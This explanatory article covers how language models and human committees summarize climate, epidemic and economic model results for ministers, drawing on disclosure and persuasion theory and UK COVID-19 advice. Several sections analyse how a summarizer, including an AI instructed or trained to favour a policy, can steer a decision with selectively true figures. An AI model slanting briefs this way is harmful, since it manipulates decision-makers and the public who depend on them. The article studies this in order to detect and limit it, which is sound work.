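# AI-written summaries of climate, epidemic and economic models for policymakers

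## How model results reach a decision-maker

Governments use quantitative models to estimate what a policy might do before anyone tries it. A climate model calculates temperatures from greenhouse gas emissions, an epidemic model infections and deaths from contact between people, and an economic model growth and borrowing from taxes and spending. Few ministers read the output itself. They read a text by an intermediary, which is the person, committee or AI system that turns the output into prose. Language models (AI systems that generate text) now do part of this work. An intermediary can get the numbers wrong, or report them all correctly and still push the reader towards one option by choosing which result comes first, which comparison to include and which caveat to leave out.

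### What the models produce

A model run is one execution of a model under stated assumptions. It produces a set of numbers, often a very large one, because models divide what they simulate into many small parts. For example, the COVID-19 model behind the US outlook for the winter of 2026–27 sorts people by age, vaccination history, virus strain and waning immunity, according to *Scenario Modeling Methods* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

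The assumptions behind a model run make up a scenario. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) separates scenario projections from forecasts. A forecast describes what its makers expect to happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held. The makers of a scenario projection usually don't assign a probability to those conditions.

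Climate projections depend on the emissions scenario used. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, designed the seven scenarios for the current round of international climate modelling. They give no probabilities for the scenarios and call plausibility a subjective judgement. They kept the set small because climate models use so much computer time. Every scenario assumes that climate change does no harm to the society that produces the emissions, because other researchers will use the results to study that harm. This assumption would surprise most readers, and it matters most in the scenarios with the greatest warming.

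Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, ran all seven scenarios through a simple climate model. The "medium" scenario, which freezes current policies at their 2025 level, leads to 2.9°C of warming by 2100 (2.2–3.9°C). The "high" scenario, in which governments roll policies back, leads to 3.3°C (2.6–4.4°C). The figures in brackets are an uncertainty range, the interval within which a model places an outcome with a stated probability, here 90%. These ranges cover uncertainty about how the climate responds to a given path of emissions, but not about whether governments will follow that path, so 2.2–3.9°C is not the likely range for this century. The label "medium" also does not mean that the scenario is the most likely one.

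Hausfather's ranges come from an ensemble, the combined output of several models or of many runs of one model. This one used 841 versions of one model. Epidemic ensembles more often combine the work of separate research teams.

Economic modellers do publish forecasts. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes the official ones for the UK's public finances, and its *Forecast evaluation report* describes the central forecast as the middle of a range of possible outcomes. The OBR shows the rest of the range with alternative scenarios and with fan charts, whose bands mark how probable the outcomes around the central forecast are. Even so, when the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* for the October 2026 Budget gives the likelihood that the government will meet its fiscal targets, that likelihood is conditional on current policy.

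### From question to decision

*The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guidance on producing sound analysis, divides the work into scoping, design, analysis and delivery. A finer division makes it easier to follow a single number. Someone commissions work on a question. Modellers choose scenarios, run their models and put the output in a table. A technical report interprets the table, a summary condenses the report, and a decision-maker reads the summary before acting.

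The US Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices was due to discuss COVID-19 boosters in June 2024. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (Loo, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of research teams, set out to estimate how much difference the committee's recommendation would make.

Officials do not always start with a question a model can answer. *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of a report on the UK's experience of the pandemic (updated in 2023), recalls that early requests to modellers were for predictions, and that officials only gradually learned to ask "what if". British officials also supplied some of the assumptions, such as the speed of the vaccine rollout. A minister's own staff may therefore have helped shape a result that the minister later receives as outside evidence.

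The six American scenarios combined three options for recommending the vaccine with two possible rates at which the virus would escape existing immunity, 20% or 50% a year. The vaccine could be recommended to nobody (apart from infants reaching the eligible age), to high-risk groups, or to everyone over six months old. Each scenario also rested on further assumptions. Even with a recommendation for everyone, the modellers assumed that only about 21% of adults would be vaccinated, as in the previous year, which matters a good deal for the wording of any summary.

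Nine teams ran the scenarios and the Hub combined their output. With fast immune escape, the ensemble gave 62,000 deaths over the year (95% range 18,000–115,000) without a recommendation and 54,000 (17,000–98,000) with a universal one. The two ranges overlap almost completely, and a reader could easily conclude that the recommendation makes no difference. That would be a mistake. Much of the doubt in each range is doubt that both scenarios share, about how bad the year will be whatever the committee does. A proper comparison holds those shared unknowns fixed, which Runge and colleagues call pairing. Loo and colleagues estimated the difference in its own right and report 9,000 deaths averted, with a 95% range of 4,000 to 14,000. Someone who simply subtracted the bounds in the table would have got 1,000 to 17,000. (The range for deaths averted is also of a different kind. It expresses how precisely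 the teams' results pin down an average effect, and says less about where any one year's figure will land.)

The results are then condensed. The Hub released its projections in June 2024 and the article followed fifteen months later, so the committee did not have its abstract, but the abstract still shows how results can change as they are summarized. Extending the recommendation from high-risk groups to everyone averts a projected 2,000 deaths (800–3,000) under fast immune escape, which the abstract describes as "thousands more lives". The abstract also says COVID-19 "was expected to cause" 54,000 deaths, although that figure comes from only one of six scenarios. A box of key points credits a 10% to 20% reduction in the disease's burden to "vaccination of all individuals", but the modellers had assumed that about one adult in five would take the vaccine. That phrase is an overgeneralization,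 a conclusion stated more broadly than the evidence allows. None of this is scandalous, but specialists left out these conditions even when describing their own results, with the full figures a page or two away.

The United States did recommend boosters for everyone that season. Loo and colleagues do not claim that their projections decided the matter.

An AI system can be used at most of these points. An official might ask a chatbot to summarize the technical report, and a minister's adviser might ask another to shorten that summary. In Hausfather's explainer, Google's language model Gemini had a smaller role, writing text descriptions of some of the charts for readers who cannot see them. One chart compares total emissions in twelve scenarios, and Gemini's description gives figures for two of them, the new high scenario and the far higher one from the previous generation. That fits the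 chart's title, which is about the high end, but a reader who depends on the description learns nothing about the other ten scenarios.

*EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) uses AI much earlier, in a system that writes reports from the Scenario Modeling Hub's raw output. A language model first reads the scenario descriptions and identifies which assumptions vary. Rules then restrict the comparisons to valid ones, such as those between two scenarios that differ in exactly one respect. A statistical procedure looks for surprising results, and the language model picks the two or three it rates most relevant to policy and writes them up. The selection has to come before the writing because the full table, which can exceed a million entries, is too large for a language model to process at once.

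When a language model writes the summary, it also judges what matters to policy. In the UK's pandemic response, this was partly the job of the secretariat of SPI-M-O, the committee that pooled the country's epidemic models. The secretariat's staff had experience in both epidemiology and policy analysis, and *Chapter 5* calls their role vital.

### Three true sentences about one table

In this invented example, a minister has to choose between three responses to an epidemic. The table shows results from an ensemble of model runs and a costing exercise. Half the runs fall above the median and half below.

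| Option | Median deaths (95% range) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No measures | 1,000 (300–4,000) | £0 |
| Partial measures | 600 (200–2,200) | £200m |
| Full closure | 400 (150–900) | £900m |

Suppose the minister has time for one sentence. Here are three candidates.

- Partial measures avert 40% of median deaths.
- Full closure lowers the upper bound by 78%.
- Going from partial measures to full closure costs £3.5m per death averted at the medians.

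All of them follow from the table. Partial measures lower the median from 1,000 deaths to 600, or by 40%. Full closure lowers the upper bound from 4,000 to 900, or by 77.5%, which rounds to 78%. Moving from partial measures to full closure costs another £700m and lowers the median by another 200 deaths, which is £3.5m per death avoided.

A minister who reads only the 40% figure will probably choose partial measures, without learning that full closure averts 60% or that partial measures still leave a bad case of 2,200 deaths. The 78% figure favours full closure, but it leaves out the £900m bill, the 45% by which partial measures lower the same bound, and the small chance of ending up anywhere near that bound (about one in forty, if the range leaves equal chances at each end). The £3.5m figure supports stopping at partial measures, but it depends heavily on the starting point. Measured against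 doing nothing, full closure costs £1.5m per death averted, which is equally true and sounds less than half as bad. The £3.5m figure also uses only the medians, so it doesn't show a minister who mainly fears a catastrophe how much protection the extra £700m buys.

Someone who wanted no measures could also truthfully write that the three ranges overlap. This could lead readers to make the same mistake as with the overlapping ranges in the American projections, and the invented table lacks the paired comparison that would correct it.

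These sentences use emphasis framing, which makes some true results prominent and leaves others in the background. Equivalence framing is narrower and states the same quantity in different but logically equivalent words. For example, full closure "prevents 600 of 1,000 deaths" or "leaves 400 of 1,000 people to die". Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, also counts changes of scale as equivalence framing, such as giving a figure per day instead of per year. Brugman notes that wordings with the same logical content may not carry the same information, since listeners take the choice of words as a clue to what the speaker favours. That clue may be a good one when the speaker is a human adviser, but a language model's wording may reflect little more than which phrasing was common in its training text.

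The World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* reports that the highest emissions scenario in the new set is lower than in earlier sets, but that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. A briefing with room for only one of these facts would either reassure or alarm the reader, depending on which it included.

Here, an omission means a missing result, option, assumption or caveat that could change the decision. Most of what a summary leaves out would not change it. Some omissions happen before the summary is written. *Chapter 5* points out that epidemic models cannot be used to weigh deaths against economic and social harm, so the cost column in the invented table must have come from somewhere else. Whoever put pounds next to deaths, and left out lost schooling, had already made a choice about what the minister would weigh.

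### Error, slant and steering

A summary of the invented table can contain a false claim. For example, "Full closure halves median deaths" is wrong because the fall is 60%, and anyone with the table can catch the error. The usual measure is factual accuracy, the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Datta and colleagues set a strict version for numbers, requiring that a computation on the data reproduce every figure in the text.

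The 40%, 78% and £3.5m sentences all pass that test, and a summary made up of any one of them scores 100%. Fact-checking compares the claims in a summary with the source, so it doesn't detect what the summary leaves out.

Coverage, the share of the source's important findings that appear in the summary, is the obvious supplement, but someone has to list those findings. Suppose the list has six entries: the fall in median deaths, the fall in the upper bound and the cost, for each of the two sets of measures. The 40% sentence and the 78% sentence then cover one finding each, although they point the minister to different options. The £3.5m sentence covers none, because incremental cost is not on the list. Low coverage is a warning that something is missing, but it does not show which option the omission favours. Datta and colleagues partly define coverage by the findings in summaries that experts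 wrote, which is sensible, but the measure then does not penalise an AI system for leaving out whatever the experts habitually leave out. Full coverage does not rule out slant either, because a summary with all six findings can still open with the 78%.

This kind of slant can occur unintentionally. Datta and colleagues want their system to prioritise comparisons with large effects or surprising patterns, which is a reasonable rule for keeping a report readable. If a crude version of that rule ranked the percentage reductions in the invented table by size, the 78% would come first, and the brief would lean towards full closure even though nobody involved had a view about closures. Human intermediaries have similar habits. In autumn 2020, four British modelling groups produced scenarios for the winter, and many news outlets concentrated on the most pessimistic of the four.

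Deliberate steering can produce the same text. An aide who wants the closure might put the 78% first or instruct a language model to stress worst cases, or a supplier might train the model to favour certain policies. Economists have worked out formally how far a sender can move a decision this way without lying. Readers cannot distinguish steering from an innocent ranking rule by the text alone, because the difference lies in why somebody chose the words. The evidence has to come from the instructions and drafts, or from a pattern over many briefs. One brief that leads with the upper bound is not reason enough to investigate, but it is worth investigating if an office's summaries lead with the upper bound whenever the minister is known to favour strict measures and with the median otherwise.

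The AQuA Book distinguishes verification, which checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. It also recommends, but does not require, a proportionate check that any communication is "an accurate reflection of the analytical results". An official could read that as advice to check each sentence against the table, and all three of the minister's candidate sentences would pass that check. To reject any of them, the official would have to ask whether someone who had read only that sentence would choose differently after seeing the whole table.

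## What theory says a summary can do to a decision

Since about 1950, statisticians and economists have studied how a report changes its reader's choice. Much of their work assumes a reader who draws every valid inference from the text and never gets a probability wrong, which no real minister can do. If a report still influences such a reader, the cause cannot be carelessness or a weakness for vivid wording.

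### Better for one decision, worse for another

A summary that adds no outside knowledge contains only information that was already in the output of the model runs. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, worked out what this implies for decisions. Blackwell uses "experiment" to mean any source of information whose message depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the true state of the world. Source A is more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, a person with A can do at least as well as a person with B. Blackwell related this to a simpler test: whether someone could produce B's message from A's, possibly using chance but without any further information about the true state. If A passes the test, it is always more informative than B. Blackwell proved the converse for cases with two possible states of the world, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons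 of Experiments*, removed the last restrictions on the general result.

Anyone who has the full output can write the summary from it, so the full output is at least as useful as the summary for every decision. However, Blackwell's theorem ignores the time and effort of reading. His ordering ranks a table with a million entries above a one-page brief drawn from it, but a minister with a meeting in ten minutes can't use the table. In practice, the choice is between short texts, and the ordering often ranks neither above the other.

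Suppose an epidemic is equally likely to be mild, moderate or severe. One brief reports only whether it is mild, and another reports only whether it is severe. A minister should close schools only in a severe epidemic, while a hospital manager should cancel staff leave in a moderate or severe one. With the "severe or not" brief, the minister is always right. With the "mild or not" brief, the minister is wrong a third of the time, which is no better than having no brief and never closing schools. The reverse is true for the hospital manager. Whether one AI system writes better summaries than another therefore depends on the decision, unless one system's summaries contain everything in the other's.

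### Why hiding bad news should fail

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that leaving out awkward results, without lying, does not mislead an alert reader. Grossman's example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so discloses the number. Economists call this unravelling.

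By the same reasoning, if officials who want a school closure give their minister a brief with no cost figure, the minister should assume that the cost is very high.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

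Both results need strong conditions. Grossman's argument covers only facts that are easy to communicate and verify. Grossman's example of a fact that is neither is a doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, which might take four years of medical school to explain to a patient. The output of an epidemic ensemble is closer to that example than to a fact that is easy to explain and check. Milgrom's proof also requires that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information.

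Milgrom then considered a version of the game that fits summaries much better, in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, fewer than the salesman has. In the equilibrium Milgrom describes, the salesman reports the most favourable observations the limit allows, and the buyer assumes that every unreported observation is no better than the worst reported one. The salesman no longer discloses everything, even though the buyer is as suspicious as before.

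In an invented example, a brief has room for three of twenty results. Each result has a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it supports a closure, and the scores are independent, with every value equally likely. An official who wants the closure reports the top three, which are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86. A minister who takes these as typical will put the average support at 0.90. A sceptical minister assumes they are the top three, reasons that the other seventeen lie between 0 and 0.86 and should average about 0.43, and so estimates 0.50 for all twenty. The sceptical minister avoids the bias but doesn't know, as the official does, whether the seventeen missing results are unusually weak or unusually strong.

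Real readers are often less sceptical than this. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would react. A minister faces few epidemics and is seldom told what a brief omitted, so has little chance to learn how suspicious to be.

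### Advice that nobody can check

A decision-maker may be unable to verify what an adviser says. "The outlook is serious", for example, can't be checked against a table. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses this situation, which economists now call cheap talk. In its model, the adviser knows the truth, the decision-maker doesn't, and the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, the adviser divides the possible states of the world into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth.

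The standard example, as presented in lecture slides from Columbia University, assumes that every state is equally likely and that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wanted. Applied to an epidemic, severity can lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The minister wants restrictions exactly as strict as the epidemic is severe, and the adviser wants them 15 points stricter. Because of this disagreement, the adviser cannot credibly report a precise number. If the minister believed the number, the adviser would add 15. A minister who expected that would subtract 15, and the adviser would then have a reason to add more.

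The minister can still believe the adviser, however, if the adviser says only "low" when severity is below 20 and "high" when it is above. The minister responds with restrictions at the midpoints of those ranges, 10 and 60. At a severity of 19, the adviser would like restrictions of 34, which is slightly closer to 10 than to 60, so the adviser has no reason to lie. If the adviser's bias is only 2 points, up to five grades are possible. At 25 points or more, the adviser's words carry no information. Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that advice can be more informative the closer the two sides' preferences are. A minister who reads only "high" may therefore blame the science for vagueness that comes from the adviser's bias.

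Two later results complicate the obvious remedies. *Noisy talk* (2007) adds random communication errors to the same set-up and finds that, for almost every level of bias, a small enough amount can leave people better off. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gives the decision-maker an independent source of information and finds that this can make the adviser's messages less informative. Both results show that an adviser with an agenda will respond to safeguards, and that a safeguard's value depends partly on that response, though neither is a reason to communicate carelessly or for ministers to avoid independent sources.

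### Persuading a minister who makes no mistakes

The adviser in the cheap-talk game cannot prove anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyzes how much a sender can achieve by choosing a reporting rule in advance, showing it to the reader and then following it honestly. Its example is a prosecutor who designs an investigation to persuade a judge, and the same numbers can be applied to an epidemic.

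Suppose 30 out of every 100 epidemics are severe. The minister wants to act in a severe epidemic and not in a mild one, and regards the two mistakes as equally bad. The minister therefore acts whenever the chance of a severe epidemic is at least 0.5. The summarizer's objective is for the minister to act every time. Its rule is to write "act" whenever the epidemic is severe, and with probability 3/7 when it is mild.

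| | Summary says "act" | Summary says "don't act" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 severe epidemics | 30 | 0 |
| 70 mild epidemics | 30 | 40 |

The summary reads "act" in 60 cases, and the epidemic is severe in half of them. That share is just high enough for the minister to act in all 60. The minister would have acted in only the 30 severe cases with an honest summary, and in none without a summary, because the 0.3 probability of a severe epidemic is below the threshold for acting.

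The summarizer's rule is public, and each time the minister correctly applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Yet the minister makes the right choice in 70 cases (the 30 severe epidemics and the 40 mild ones with "don't act"), exactly as many as with no summary, so only the summarizer has benefited from the modelling. An honest summary would have raised that number to 100.

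The fraction 3/7 is the largest that works, because with more false alarms "act" would mean a chance below 0.5 and the minister would ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule restricts the summarizer only by requiring the reader's updated beliefs to average out to the starting probability. In the example, the minister believes 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages 0.3. For a yes-or-no decision like this one, the summarizer can therefore get action in at most a share of cases equal to the starting probability divided by the minister's threshold, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. That limit rises to 75% for a minister who acts at 0.4 and falls to a third for one who requires 0.9.

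Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if a minister promised in advance to act only when certain that the epidemic will be severe, the summarizer would have to reveal everything. The promise would be hard to keep, because a minister who faces a 90% chance of a severe epidemic will want to act. Checking the summary is easier. After reading "act", the minister in the example is exactly undecided, so even a little extra information is useful. After "don't act", extra information is of no use, because this summarizer writes those words only when the epidemic is certain to be mild.

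The result also depends on the kind of decision. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist pays for a study to influence a politician who picks a policy from a continuous scale. If losses grow with the square of the distance from the preferred policy, the lobbyist does best with either a fully revealing study or no study, depending on how closely the lobbyist's preferred policy follows the facts. A slanted study is never the uniquely best choice. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that industry-funded studies do often favour the industry. They suggest that the audience may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort the results afterwards, or that real payoffs may differ from those in the example. If the theory is roughly right, a minister deciding whether to close schools is more exposed to this kind of slant than one deciding how many tests to buy.

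The rise from 30% to 60% depends entirely on the numbers in the example. We cannot learn from a theorem how often real summaries are slanted this way, how many officials care enough about a decision to slant a brief, or how far real ministers move in response. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would gain the sender more, so 60% is the maximum, but only if the reader reasons perfectly. If a minister believed that "act" always meant a severe epidemic, a summarizer who knew this could write "act" every time. The minister would then act in all 100 cases and be right in 30, far worse than with no summary.

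Laboratory tests support the theory's predictions about the direction of effects more than their size. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) varied whether senders could commit to a reporting rule and whether their messages were verifiable. In theory, commitment should make unverifiable messages more informative because the reader has a reason to believe them. It should make verifiable messages less informative because the sender no longer has to disclose everything to avoid suspicion. Subjects broadly responded in these directions, but some senders revealed more than the theory predicts when their messages were verifiable and less when they were not. This result mildly supports linking each claim in a summary to its source.

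### Replacing the adviser with a language model

The advisers in these theories all prefer a particular decision. A language model asked for a neutral summary may have no preference about school closures, unless an aide or the supplier has given it one. The motive doesn't affect the minister's calculation, because a false alarm in 3 out of 7 mild epidemics does the same damage whether it comes from an ambitious aide or from a cautious style that the model picked up in training.

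Motive affects the rate of false alarms. A calculating summarizer stops at 3/7 of mild epidemics to keep the minister's attention, but a system with no goal could have any rate. If it writes "act" in 20% of mild epidemics, there is a 68% chance that an epidemic is severe when the summary says "act", and a minister who follows the summaries is right in 86 cases out of 100. If the rate is 60%, that chance falls to 42%, and a minister who knew this would ignore the summaries. A minister who didn't know would keep following them and be right in 58 cases, fewer than the 70 with no summary. So a system with no goal can do more harm than a clever manipulator if nobody has measured its rate of false alarms.

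Scepticism is also harder to justify when whoever or whatever wrote the summary had no motive to hide anything. The apple buyer can treat silence as bad news because the seller would have mentioned good news. If a language model leaves out the cost of a closure because the table was long, the omission is not evidence about the cost, and a minister who assumes the worst will be wrong. Nor will suspicion make the system include more next time, unless it leads an official to change the instructions or a customer to change supplier.

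Kamenica and Gentzkow's model assumes that the minister knows the adviser's reporting rule, meaning how often the adviser would recommend action in each kind of situation. Few human advisers could state their own rule, but an office can estimate an AI system's rule by testing it. Staff could give the system a thousand invented epidemics, half of them mild and half severe, and count how often it recommends action in each group. The estimate would hold only for the version and instructions tested, because a supplier's update or one extra sentence in an aide's instructions could change the rule.

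Even a minister who knows the summarizer's rule exactly, as in the worked example, is not fully protected from it. Publishing a slanted rule can make it more effective. A summarizer who wants action and cannot show its rule has reason to write "act" every time, so an alert minister will stop reading. Once the minister can verify that the rule never misses a severe epidemic and raises a false alarm in 3/7 of mild ones, "act" becomes believable enough to follow.

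The format determines whether the minister can see what the summary withheld. A link to the full output formally meets Milgrom's condition, but few people will search a table with a million entries for a number they don't know the summary left out. A fixed template comes closer to meeting the condition in practice. If every brief must give the median, the upper bound and the cost for each option, an empty box is hard to overlook. The choice of boxes then matters a great deal, and officials have to make it before they know which results will be inconvenient.

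Human advisers also differ from one another, while many offices may use the same language model. Suppose ten cities face the same mild epidemic, and each has its own summarizer with an independent 3/7 chance of a false alarm. The chance that all ten raise one is about 1 in 4,800. If the cities share a system that gives them all the same answer, that chance rises to 3 in 7. The average number of false alarms is the same in both cases, but with a shared system no city can learn anything from its neighbours' summaries.

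Sharing a summarizer also makes a second opinion less useful. A minister who consults two independent summarizers of this kind, and acts only when both say "act", will be right in about 87 cases out of 100. With two copies that always agree, the figure stays at 70. Copies of a language model do sometimes disagree, because they usually generate text with some randomness. Asking twice may therefore catch a random error, but it is much less likely to catch a bias that both copies acquired in training. Language models from different companies may also share some of those biases if they learned from similar text.

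### How sure is sure enough

An honest summarizer with no preference between the options still has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to write "a severe epidemic is coming". Richard Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision always involves values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is sufficient, and how much is sufficient depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. In Rudner's examples, we would require more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

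A minister who acts only when the chance of a severe epidemic is at least 0.5 is treating a missed epidemic and a false alarm as equally bad. Someone who thinks a missed epidemic is nine times as bad should act once the chance reaches 0.1. If the chance is 0.3 and the brief reads "we do not expect a severe epidemic", the summarizer has imposed the minister's values on a reader who may think a missed epidemic is much worse than a false alarm.

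Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and leave the value judgments to whoever makes the decision. Jeffrey added that no single threshold could suit every decision a finding may inform, because the stakes differ. Reporting the probability works well for the epidemic brief, which can give it as 0.3. Rudner had anticipated the reply and objected that a scientist who reports 0.3 has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3. In practice, scenarios also usually come without probabilities, so the summarizer may have none to report.

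Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver from a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks harm to the public. Researchers make many such judgements before they calculate a probability. In later work, Douglas argued that values may help settle how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence. On this view, an official who dislikes lockdowns may not lower the projected death toll for that reason.

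Gregor Betz (2013) argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. A scientist who replaces "There will be 600 deaths" with "Under these assumptions, the ensemble's 95% range runs from 200 to 2,200 deaths" runs hardly any risk of being wrong, and so need not weigh one kind of error against another.

This answer works well for single sentences but less well for summaries. In the three-option example, more hedging would have taken up space without settling which of the three accurate sentences to show the minister. A defender of Betz could say that the minister should choose, by telling the summarizer beforehand which outcomes matter. That works if somebody asks. But an official who types "summarize this in one page" leaves that choice to the language model, along with the decision about when a result is certain enough to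 state without hedging.

Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) offers a different standard for advisers and describes four roles they can take. A pure scientist publishes findings without regard to their use, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a particular course, and an honest broker sets out the range of possible courses so that the decision-maker can choose by their own values. Pielke does not object to open advocacy, but does object to "stealth advocacy", in which an expert claims to report only the science while narrowing the choice to one option. A brief that gives the minister only the most favourable number for a closure also narrows the choice in this way.

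Pielke thought that honest brokering usually takes a committee with varied views, because one expert rarely sees all the options. An office could get a rough substitute with little effort by asking a language model for the strongest accurate case for the closure and, separately, the strongest accurate case against it. In the earlier example with twenty results, the minister would have the three highest scores and the three lowest, and would know that the other fourteen lie in between. But neither brief would include an option that nobody had modelled.

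## Case histories: epidemic and economic advice written by people

In early March 2020, the scientists advising the British government on COVID-19 had not yet modelled a lockdown in much detail. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, later told the UK's public inquiry that they should have spent more time on it, but that it had been unclear whether such radical measures were politically acceptable. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the inquiry's report on government decision-making, attributes this caution partly to ministers, who had not clearly stated their aims or said which measures they would never accept. Even a fair summary of the modelling could therefore not have given ministers detailed results on a lockdown.

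But ministers' advisers had discussed strong measures. According to the Government Office for Science (2024), which provided SAGE's secretariat, work on restrictions began in January. On 25 February the advisers considered a package that, judging by experience abroad, had a realistic chance of stopping the epidemic from growing. This is consistent with Edmunds's account, because a committee can discuss a package before anyone calculates in detail what a lockdown would do. Guesses about politics were probably not the only cause of delay. According to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor, the inquiry also found that containment had failed by 12 March, but that the experts did not advise a change of policy because they didn't know how widely the virus was spreading.

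### From several models to one statement

The modellers' work went through two committees before it reached ministers. The first, SPI-M-O, compared results from teams at Imperial College London, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, the universities of Warwick and Exeter, and other institutions. (Imperial's statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has sections on eight of its own models.) SPI-M-O reported to the second, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE added evidence from fields such as virology and behavioural science and advised the government.

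SPI-M-O regularly estimated R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. At first the modellers agreed on a figure by discussion. From about May 2020 they combined their estimates statistically, using at least three models and often more than ten. *Chapter 5* reports that they gave every model the same weight and notes that another method might be better in future. The combined estimate described transmission two or three weeks earlier.

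Combining estimates can hide an important disagreement. Suppose, in an invented case, that five models put R at 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 1.20 and 1.25. The average is 1, which suggests a steady epidemic, but three models show infections falling and two show them rising. After six rounds of transmission, new infections would fall by more than 60% with an R of 0.85 and almost triple with an R of 1.20. SPI-M-O published ranges, and a range of 0.80 to 1.25 is more informative than the average. But a minister couldn't tell from the range that the models fall into two groups, or that the groups might have used different data.

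For scenarios that ran months ahead, specialists compared the model runs instead of averaging them, and reported what they had learned from the differences. Before England lifted its third lockdown in 2021, for example, they concluded that vaccination alone would almost certainly not produce widespread immunity, and that another large wave was therefore highly likely. They also recommended that ministers relax the rules when the data allowed it, not on fixed dates. *Chapter 5* presents this emphasis on conclusions over numbers as a feature of consensus. It probably makes the advice easier to use, but it also gives whoever writes the statement more influence over what ministers learn.

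SAGE met 105 times on COVID-19. After each meeting, its secretariat wrote minutes in the form of a consensus statement. SAGE's co-chairs, government chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and England's chief medical officer Chris Whitty, signed off the minutes and also briefed ministers in person. They often went straight from SAGE to the government's emergency committee, so ministers could hear an oral summary before they had a written one. By the time ministers heard a number, it might already have passed through a research team's paper, SPI-M-O's statement and SAGE's discussion.

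The format goes back to Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the UK's response to swine flu, in which she asked for a single rounded statement of scientific advice. Working this way makes a mistake in one team's code less likely to reach ministers, because other teams have produced their own estimates. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, said the group questioned results that stood out and sometimes found that a team had used different data or assumptions. If the result still differed and was scientifically sound, the group reflected the difference in the confidence it attached to its advice.

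Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave another reason. He said a prime minister who received several competing opinions would ask the advisers which one to listen to and end up relying on one person's view. If he is right, a minister without a committee's consensus would probably follow one adviser's preference rather than weigh all the opinions carefully.

Medley put the delay at two calendar days at most, and Hallett considers it worthwhile. A two-day delay still does real harm in an epidemic, because infections rise by nearly 60% in that time if they double every three days.

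### Disagreements the minutes left out

SAGE's minutes did not record minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in SPI-M-O, told the inquiry that reporting a single view gives policymakers too few options and so steers them toward a particular course, intentionally or not. Readers could also mistake a majority view for a unanimous one.

Whitty accepted that this was a potential weakness, but pointed out that ministers had other ways to hear about disagreements. He and Vallance tried to convey the range of opinion in their briefings, and officials from government departments attended SAGE's meetings. Hallett is only partly persuaded, because a briefing helps only the people who attend it, and it isn't clear that the officials felt able to challenge minutes they thought were inaccurate.

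Stating how sure the scientists were would have helped. The Government Office for Science quotes minutes from September 2020 that did this well. They recorded high confidence that hospital admissions were increasing and moderate confidence that R was higher than the latest estimates. But the Office was defending its own system, and Hallett found that SAGE used such ratings only occasionally. Whitty thought SAGE should have used them more thoroughly from the start.

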